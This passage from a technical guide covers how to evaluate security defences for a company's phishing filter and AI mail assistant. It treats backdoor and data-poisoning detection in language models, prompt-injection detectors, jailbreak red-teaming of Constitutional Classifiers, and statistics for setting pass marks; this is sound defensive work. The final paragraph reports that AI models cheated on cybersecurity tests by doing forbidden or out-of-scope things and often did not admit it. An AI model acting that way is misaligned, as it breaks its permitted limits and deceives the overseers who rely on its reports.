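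However, this requires examples of the trigger, which the defender may not have until after an attack. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rather than detecting whether a model has one, so it would help the company investigate an incident but not approve a newly delivered assistant.

### How well detectors work

Most attackers will probably use something simpler than cryptography, and detectors find many simple backdoors. The largest public test was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, while trigger inversion searches for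 an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Weight analysis is faster but becomes much less effective on large models.

In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.0, meaning they scored every backdoored model above every clean one. But every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so weak backdoors are not always much harder to find. A phisher who can send many messages may be satisfied with a trigger that works a third of the time, so a supplier should report detection rates for weak backdoors as well as strong ones.

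Detectors in the programme also raised false alarms over "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without any tampering, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts can still matter to the company, because a phisher can exploit any phrase that reliably gets phishing past the filter, whether or not anybody planted it.

A small test can establish little about how often a backdoor detector raises false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Its published false positive rate had come from models trained with a single recipe. After a correction, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. But with only six clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

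*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new inputs, without access to its parameters. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations on backdoored models and raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 iterations on clean ones. If iterations were independent and models alike, a tester would need 106 iterations for a 90% chance of finding a trigger. The same number of iterations on a clean model would carry a 16% chance of a false alarm. But the models differed considerably. The method found triggers in 7.0% of iterations on Qwen-3, and both false alarms came from Llama 3.2.

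Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The company's scanner lets a model generate text freely to see whether it reproduces poisoned data it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on one backdoor and found that only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. That is a weak signal, but a test of one backdoor doesn't establish the scanner's overall error rate.

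If a scan finds a backdoor, the company should reject the model rather than try to repair it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Certified limits on poisoned records

When the company trains a model itself, it can limit how much influence any one record has. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents, so adding a record affects one part and can change at most one vote. (PATE, described earlier, uses a similar vote to protect privacy.)

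Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With two possible answers and an odd number of models, the verdict is therefore safe against

r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2

added records. Suppose the company trains 25 filters, and 18 call a message phishing while 7 call it ordinary. Then r is 5. Five poisoned records could at worst make the vote 13 to 12, which is still a verdict of phishing, but a sixth could reverse it. Replacing a record counts as two changes, because the old version may have been in a different part from the new one.

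The company's requirement assumes an attacker who can submit 200 false reports. To withstand them, the company would need at least 401 filters, even if all the filters agreed. With 100,000 training messages, each filter would learn from only about 250. A better option is to assign reports to parts by the account that sent them. An attacker with five accounts could then influence at most five of the 25 filters, however many reports each account sent, and the 18–7 verdict would stay the same. This works only if the attacker can't create more accounts.

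The certified limits depend heavily on how much data a model needs. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to be accurate, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

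As with randomised smoothing, a certified verdict may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as adding the trigger to an input would not fool a model trained on clean data. Phishers can write whatever they like, so the company still needs its separate test for evasion.

Voting can help language models too. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of the data used to teach a small model people's preferences. In one case, a vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.49%. These results were measured against one attack and are not certified limits. Running 20 models for every answer would also be expensive for an assistant that reads all the company's mail.

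### Provenance, signing and access control

The company can't partition the supplier's training data, and checking a sample of it would not reveal a few hundred bad documents. Even with the company's own 200,000 fine-tuning messages, a reviewer would have to read about 2,400 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned ones, and would then have to recognise it. For the same chance with the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, a reviewer would have to read more than three million documents, assuming they averaged 1,000 tokens each. Controls therefore have to apply to every record as it enters the dataset.

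Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and provenance checks alongside other defences. For the mail system, the company could require the following:

- **Source:** the training program rejects any record without a known source and date, and limits how much each account can contribute.
- **Access:** nobody can change the training data or the finished model without a second person's approval.
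- **Signature:** the mail system refuses to load a model file unless it carries the supplier's valid digital signature.

Testers can check each of these requirements without guessing a trigger. They can try to violate it, for example by submitting a record with no source or changing one byte of the model file.

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. This protects against an attack that Reese and colleagues describe, in which someone downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. But a supplier can still sign a backdoored model, either dishonestly or without knowing that the training data was poisoned. The company should ask the supplier where the training data came from and who could change it, though it may have to take the answers largely on trust.

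Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue a command to do this kind of harm. The block on mail to new addresses works the same way. It would stop a backdoored assistant from sending invoices to a stranger even if the company never discovered the trigger, but not from giving an employee the wrong bank details in a summary.

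## When the model is itself the detector

The mail filter is a security control as well as a target. So are malware scanners, network intrusion detectors, and the filters that companies put around language models. They all look for something rare, so they can be right 99% of the time even when almost all their alarms are false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a million messages arrive and 100 of them are malicious. The filter flags 99% of the malicious messages and 1% of the ordinary ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. This share is called precision. With b for the base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

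precision = b × TPR / [ b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR ]

For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives FPR = b × TPR / (1 − b). Here that is 99 / 999,900, or about 0.01%, so the filter can wrongly flag only about one ordinary message in 10,000. Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 100 malicious messages with a 1% false positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%.

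Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to a small computer site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson worried mainly about how false alarms would affect the person reading them. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

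This problem did not show up in the company's test, because 2% of the test messages were phishing. The filter raised 180 true alarms and 98 false ones, a precision of 65%. If only one message in 10,000 is malicious, the same filter has a precision of 0.9%. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar drop in precision for a prompt-injection detector. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was above 0.98 on held-out data. Its precision was 89% if one input in ten was an attack, but 7% if one in 1,000 was.

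Base rates are seldom known exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also notes that the acceptable precision depends on how much work or disruption an alarm causes and how much harm it prevents. Many more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a telephone call before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. For the mail company, 9,999 messages in a quarantine folder are a nuisance, but reviewing them at half an hour each would take an analyst about 5,000 hours.

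One remedy is to run the strictest check only where the stakes are high, which raises the base rate. Suppose a twentieth of the company's mail mentions payments or passwords, and that twentieth contains nearly all the malicious messages. Then about one in 500 checked messages is malicious, instead of one in 10,000.

### From error costs to a threshold

The company can derive the filter's threshold from the costs of its two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a message is malicious, c_M the cost of missing a malicious message, and c_F the cost of quarantining an ordinary one. Delivering the message costs p × c_M on average, and quarantining it costs (1 − p) × c_F. Quarantine is cheaper when

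p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for quarantining a message is a 1% chance that it is harmful. The filter should then quarantine even a message that is 98% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 2% is above the threshold.

Developers can also put the costs into the training loss. With y = 1 for a malicious message and y = 0 for an ordinary one, the cost-weighted version of cross-entropy is

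loss = −c_M × y × log(p) − c_F × (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

A model that minimises this loss gives a message a score above 50% exactly when its true probability of being malicious exceeds the threshold above. In principle, weighting the loss and moving the threshold therefore lead to the same decisions. In practice, weighting can focus training more on the more serious errors, but the model's scores are no longer probabilities. A developer who weights the loss and then also lowers the threshold adjusts twice for how serious the errors are.

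The scores also need correcting if attacks were more common in the training data than they are in real mail. Suppose the filter learned from data with 2% phishing and gives a message a 90% chance of being phishing, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the real base rate is one in 10,000, those odds shrink by a factor of about 200, and the chance is only about 4%. (This assumes that phishing and ordinary messages look the same in both places and only the proportions differ.)

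Many organisations cannot agree on what a missed attack costs. They can instead set a limit on false alarms and minimise misses within it:

choose the threshold t that minimises the share of attacks missed, subject to FPR(t) ≤ limit

To set the threshold, a developer scores a large set of ordinary messages and picks the lowest value that keeps the share of messages scoring above it within the permitted limit. If the limit is 0.01%, the 9,800 ordinary messages in the company's test are too few, because even one message above the threshold would break the limit.

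The company also has to repeat the exercise after every retraining. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random seeds and chose the best threshold for each on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five detectors performed almost equally well once each had its own threshold. If the company kept last month's threshold for this month's filter, it could get a very different false positive rate.

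### Ten common mistakes

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) lists ten mistakes that make security models look better than they are. The table gives an invented example of each for the mail filter.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The phishing comes from a public collection and the ordinary mail from the company |
| Inaccurate labels | Staff report annoying newsletters as phishing |
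| Data snooping | The training data contains messages newer than the test messages |
| Spurious correlations | The filter learns to recognise the public collection's header format |
| Biased parameter selection | The developer picks the threshold that scores best on the test set |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the filter with a simple list of blocked senders |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The test report gives only accuracy |
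| Base-rate fallacy | A manager reads "1% false positives" as "1% of alarms are false" |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | The filter never runs on live mail before release |
| Inappropriate threat model | Nobody tries to evade or poison the filter |

Arp and colleagues looked for these mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, tested only in the laboratory or used unsuitable performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a paper was unclear. They chose papers to cover a range of topics, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field.

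Arp and colleagues also measured how much some of the mistakes matter. In Android malware detection, researchers often collect harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. They trained DREBIN, a well-known detector, on such a mixture and separately on apps from Google Play alone. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the mixed data, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

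Another experiment compared a neural network for intrusion detection with a rule that counted network packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusual counts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the network caught 88.2% of the attack traffic and the rule caught 99.6%. The simulated attack was so conspicuous that the dataset could not show whether packet counting is a good defence or whether the neural network was worth its complexity.

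The effect was largest for programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. Contestants in a programming competition had pasted the same personal templates into all their entries. When Arp and colleagues removed unused template code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. After they retrained the programs without that code, the drop was only 6% or 7%. The method did work, but the original test had greatly exaggerated how much of its success came from recognising style.

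*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, found similar problems in research on language models. It checked 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine mistakes, some old and some specific to language models, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed 15.7% of the mistakes found in them. In one experiment, leaking 20% of the test data into fine-tuning raised the F1 score by roughly 0.08 to 0.11, enough that it could easily decide which of two detectors looks better. Such leaks are hard to rule out when a supplier does not disclose what its model was trained on.

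### Testing on the future

If the company shuffles three years of mail and holds out a random tenth for testing, the filter trains on some messages that arrived after the ones it is tested on, which no filter can do in real use. For example, it may train on the later messages of a phishing campaign and then be tested on the first.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, examined this problem in Android malware detection, where published F1 scores of up to 0.99 suggested that little work remained. They argue that two biases commonly inflate such results. Temporal bias comes from splitting the data in ways that could not happen in practice, and spatial bias from an unrealistic proportion of malware. They tested three published detectors on 129,000 apps from a period of three years. *DRMD* (2025), a later study of malware detection, summarises the conditions for a fair test:

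- Every training example is older than every test example.
- The malicious and harmless test examples come from the same period.
- The share of malicious examples in the test matches the real one.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the phishing is from 2026 and the ordinary mail is from 2024, a filter can score well by recognising the year, as some membership inference attacks did by recognising which text was newer.

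Pendlebury and colleagues summarise performance over N successive periods with the area under time, where P(k) is the score in period k:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2

A filter that scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 in three successive periods would have an AUT of 0.81. This average is useful for comparing filters, but the company also needs the separate scores, which show that this filter should have been retrained before the third period.

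Detectors decay at very different rates. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.46% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.50% on apps from 2021. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of an established malware detector fell from 0.948 to 0.905 across a test set covering about a year and a half. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that adapting to drift and resisting deliberate attacks are largely separate problems, so the company needs a time-ordered test as well as the evasion test described earlier.

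### Choosing a filter for an assistant

The company might put a detector in front of its assistant to remove planted instructions from incoming mail. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 such detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. One, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of injected emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, had been trained on the kind of material that agents read. It caught 82.2% of the attacks there and 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

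An agent reads several tool outputs during a task, and one false alarm can stop the task, so the share of tasks stopped can be higher than the share of outputs flagged. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo and would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. It classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

Liu also compared the detectors' rankings on AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark, τ-bench. The rankings by false alarm rate were similar (a rank correlation of 0.67), but the rankings by detection rate were not (0.28). A buyer can therefore learn more from a detector's published false alarm rate than from its detection rate, if the developer measured false alarms on agent data. One detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. The detection rates are also optimistic, because Liu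 used fixed attacks that were not tailored to the detectors.

Training a detector on difficult harmless examples can reduce false alarms on one set of prompts but not another. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged 48% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, and 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. After they added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data, false alarms fell to 0.1% on the specially written prompts but stayed at 31% on the public ones. A team that tested only on its own examples would have missed the remaining false alarms. Both sets of prompts were chosen to be difficult, so these results don't estimate the false alarm rate in ordinary use.

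### Confidence and abstention

An employee who sees "2% likely to be phishing" on a message can rely on that number only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the messages it scores at 2% are phishing, and likewise for every other score. Testers often measure calibration by grouping messages by score, finding the gap between the average score and the actual share of phishing in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is called the expected calibration error.

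A low calibration error doesn't show that a filter detects anything. If one message in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that scores every message at 0.01% has a calibration error of zero and catches nothing. When attacks are rare, harmless messages also dominate the average, so a filter's few high scores can be badly wrong without changing the calibration error much.

A detector with calibrated scores can abstain, which means passing uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a missed phishing message costs the company $1,000, a wrongly quarantined message costs $10, and a person can check a message without error for $2. If p is the probability that a message is phishing, the filter should deliver the message when p × 1,000 is less than 2, that is, when p is below 0.2%. It should quarantine the message when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 2, that is, when p is above 80%. A person should check everything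 in between. Without the option to check, the filter should quarantine any message with p above about 1%.

Abstention, or withholding a prediction when confidence is low, is an established response to drift in malware detection. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites two systems that do this, Transcend and Transcendent. A test of such a system has to report how many cases it abstained on as well as its accuracy on the rest, because a detector that referred every case to a person would make no errors.

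But calibration describes an average over messages, and a phisher can choose messages that score low. Of all messages scored at 0.1%, perhaps one in 1,000 is phishing. If a phisher tries forty versions of a message and sends the one with the lowest score, that message is phishing even if it scores 0.1%, however well calibrated the filter is on ordinary mail.

An attacker can also target confidence directly. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) changed inputs so that image classifiers gave the same answers but with badly distorted confidence. Because the answers stayed the same, a test of accuracy would not reveal the attacks. They needed few queries and worked with and without access to the model's internals. Existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations against them. In the mail system, an attacker could lower the filter's confidence on thousands of messages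 and overwhelm the people who check them, or raise it on a single message so that those people never see it.

Even without an attacker, models can be confidently wrong. Shire and Kim's best detector gave 32% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, and very few scores fell in the middle. A rule that sent only uncertain cases to a person would have missed nearly all these mistakes. The company should therefore require a human check for some actions, such as changing bank details, whatever the score.

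### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's jailbreak filters are an unusually well-documented example of a detector in commercial use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the model's output as it is generated and can stop the response partway through.

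They chose thresholds by the second method described above, maximising the share of jailbreaks caught within limits on false alarms. For one collection of real conversations, the limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points. The system, which guarded against requests about chemical weapons, had these results:

- **Attacks stopped:** more than 95% of jailbreak attempts failed, compared with 14% without the classifiers.
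- **Harmless requests refused:** the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.
- **Added compute:** running the model cost 23.7% more.

The study is better known for a contest in which people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak. None succeeded, but they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of customer traffic. The strongest evidence of security therefore comes from a different system than the one with the low refusal rate. The 95% comes from an automated test of the improved version that included new kinds of attack, not from people trying to defeat it.

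In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack four systems and reported all three measures for each. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Classifier compute (previous generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Customer requests refused |
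|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and response together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version saves compute by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage is a classifier that uses the language model's internal signals and needs very little compute. It checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them to a more compute-intensive classifier, which helps decide whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so that stage's threshold can be low. If the first stage caught nearly all attacks, they would be about 18 times as common in the exchanges it passed on as in all traffic.

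The lightweight classifier's training loss also takes into account the disruption caused by false alarms. The classifier scores a response continuously, and one alarm blocks everything that follows, so the loss gives most weight to the points where the classifier is most confident of harm. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation therefore increases the loss greatly. Cunningham and colleagues also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a refusal.

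The fall in compute is convincingly large, but the evidence for better security is weaker. The final version's rate is based on a single jailbreak. If that version were as vulnerable as the previous generation, testers would have found about 3.7 jailbreaks on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time (assuming independent attempts). The bounties and questions also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

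The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. The final version's rate of 0.05% is less than a seventh of the 0.38% reported in 2025, but about two thirds of the previous generation's rate in the new study. It is also higher than the two-stage system's rate. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 requests per million. If 100 of those million requests were real attacks and the system refused them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes.

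## Setting the pass mark and gathering the evidence

The mail company can now measure all four of its requirements, but it made up the limits in its table. To justify a limit, it has to connect the test result to a loss it is willing to bear, then collect enough evidence to show that the system stays within the limit.

### Where a threshold can come from

The most direct method starts with money. Let L be the loss the company will tolerate in a year, c the average cost of a successful hijack of the assistant, and N the number of attempts it expects in a year. The permitted success rate per attempt is

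p = L / (c × N)

Suppose the company will tolerate $20,000 a year in hijacking losses, a hijack costs $50,000 on average, and it expects 40 attackers a year who each try 50 times. The budget covers 0.4 hijacks in 2,000 attempts, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. If attempts are independent, the repeated-attempts formula gives each attacker a 1% chance of success. This matches the limit in the company's table (at most 1% of goals reached within 50 attempts), so the limit is about right if the guesses for cost per hijack, number of attackers and attempts per attacker are about right.

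The number of attempts is usually the least reliable estimate. If attackers automate their work and send ten times as many messages, the permitted rate falls to one in 50,000. Limiting the average cost may also not be enough, because the company might survive a $50,000 loss every two and a half years but not a single loss of $5 million. For losses that large, it should limit the chance of even one. To keep that chance at 1% a year with 40 attackers, each must have at most a 0.025% chance of success, a fortieth of the overall limit.

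Other controls can relax the limit on how often the model may fail. If the block on mail to new addresses makes nine out of ten hijacks harmless, the assistant can be hijacked ten times as often for the same loss. This holds only if attackers can't choose hijacks that the block doesn't stop, such as making the assistant write a false summary.

A second method compares the new system with the one it replaces, in this case employees who read their own mail and sometimes obeyed fraudulent requests. The company should compare yearly losses rather than rates per message. Employees get suspicious and warn each other, whereas an attacker can try one message after another on software, and every copy may fall for the same one. If a drill showed that employees obeyed 3% of fraudulent requests, holding the assistant to the same rate would allow 150 times the rate the company just calculated.

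Developers often compare a new model with their previous one, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Beating the older model is evidence of progress, but it can't serve as a pass mark unless the older model was secure enough.

The third method sets the limit at the point where attacks stop being profitable. If an attempt costs the attacker a and a success brings in g, attacks lose money on average when the probability of success, p, is below a / g. For a message that costs five cents to send and could steal $5,000, that limit is one in 100,000. The limit is easier to meet when attempts are expensive, for example because the attacker loses an account with each failure.

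Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure the cost in time. Their hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get harmful requests answered while the developer records how long it takes. If r is the number of requests, Q the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) the time spent getting past the safeguards, then

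chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and asks for ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer then estimates how many novices would persist that long. If few would, the safeguards remove most of the risk even though a patient attacker can beat them. The developer also subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, so the method accounts for both the attacker's effort and the existing risk.

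### What a clean result supports

Suppose the company attacks its assistant n times and every attempt fails. The true success rate p may still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 95% confidence, 300 independent trials without a failure support a limit of 1%, and a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000 trials. By the same rule, the 129 browser scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack support a limit no lower than about 2.3%.

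If some attacks succeed, the company needs more trials to support the same limit:

| Successful attacks found | Trials to support 1% | Trials to support 0.02% | Trials to support 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 23,700 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 | 63,000 |

To test the assistant, the company could make 15,000 single attempts or make 50 attempts at each of 300 goals, also 15,000 in total. The second design is better because it tests the requirement as written and doesn't rely on attempts at the same goal being independent.

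The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck 5% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being secure. A short test also fails many good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the company runs 630 trials and allows two failures, it has the same protection against a bad system, and this assistant passes 97% of the time.

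The company has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good will pass too many bad systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop that instead keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Related tests and attackers who learn

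The 3/n rule applies only to independent trials, but test cases are often variations on a few ideas. Suppose the company's 300 messages come from 30 templates, with ten messages each. If messages from the same template always succeed or fail together, the company has only 30 independent trials, and a clean result supports a limit of only about 10%.

In less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of trials by

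1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ (rho) measures how alike cases in the same group are, from 0 to 1. With ten messages per template and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 messages are then worth about 55, which supports a limit of about 5.5%. New templates would therefore tell the company more than extra copies of old ones.

A larger sample doesn't help with attackers who learn. The calculation covers attacks drawn from the same source as the test, and a real attacker will look for something the test left out. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded far less often against GPT-5.6 Sol than other people's attacks did. Millions more attempts by GPT-Red would have measured its success rate more precisely, but would not have shown how often the other attacks succeed.

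Expert testers can partly fill this gap because they change their methods as they go. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. At first, the testers thought attackers couldn't exploit these flaws. After more work, they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack, which a fixed list of attacks would probably have missed, worked about half the time.

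The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is also a useful measure. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025, this time rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. A pass mark could use the same measure, for example "no universal jailbreak in 200 hours of work by experts who know the defences".

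The rule also works with hours in place of trials. If testers discover jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 3,000 hours supports an upper limit of one per 1,000 hours. The contest over Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers produced a result of about that size. But if 10,000 users each spent an hour trying, a rate of one per 1,000 hours would lead to ten discoveries.

A bounty, a reward for anyone who breaks the system, attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire. An unclaimed bounty is little evidence of security unless the developer knows how many capable people tried and for how long. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers large sums for success, giving them at least the information and resources real attackers have, and choosing people with no shares in the company. They also suggest buying jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to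 what a novice might pay.

### Several criteria at once

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing drugs means considering side effects, price and availability as well as how long patients live. Security measures have side effects too. The company's requirement for the assistant already covers security and usefulness (at least 95% of ordinary tasks completed). The company could also require, for example, that the assistant refuse at most one legitimate request in 200 and that the defences add at most 25% to the cost of running it.

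Averaging the four results into one score would let a good result make up for an unacceptable one. For example, an assistant that stops 90% of attacks and completes 99% of tasks averages 94.5%, while one that stops 99.9% of attacks and completes 85% of tasks averages about 92.5%. Neither is acceptable, and the first lets through a hundred times as many attacks despite its higher average.

Even a score for security alone can hide failures. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The table gives the share of tests with a harmful outcome:

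| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Disrupted service | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy lowered Astra's overall rate but did not reduce leaks. The small differences may be noise. OpenAI also made the tests difficult on purpose, so the rates don't apply to normal use. Still, a company worried about confidential mail should look at the 4.5% rather than the 3.0%.

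A system that breaks one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, so if it must pass every test, it has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Requiring every pass also makes a good system more likely to be rejected. If an assistant has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing them all. The company can improve those odds with larger tests.

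A chart of two measures is often better than a combined score for comparing models. OpenAI plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra did better than its predecessors on both, so we can rank it above them without deciding how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

### When developers optimise the measure

A pass mark gives developers a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

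A developer can also optimise a measure by accident, by selecting among versions of a system. Suppose a team tests 14 versions of an assistant, all of them exactly at the security limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. There is a 51% chance that at least one passes, and the team will want to release that one. The team should choose a version using one set of tests, then run the final test once, on attacks that were not used to make the choice.

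The model itself may take shortcuts to get a high score. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests by doing something forbidden or out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and models often did not admit it afterwards.

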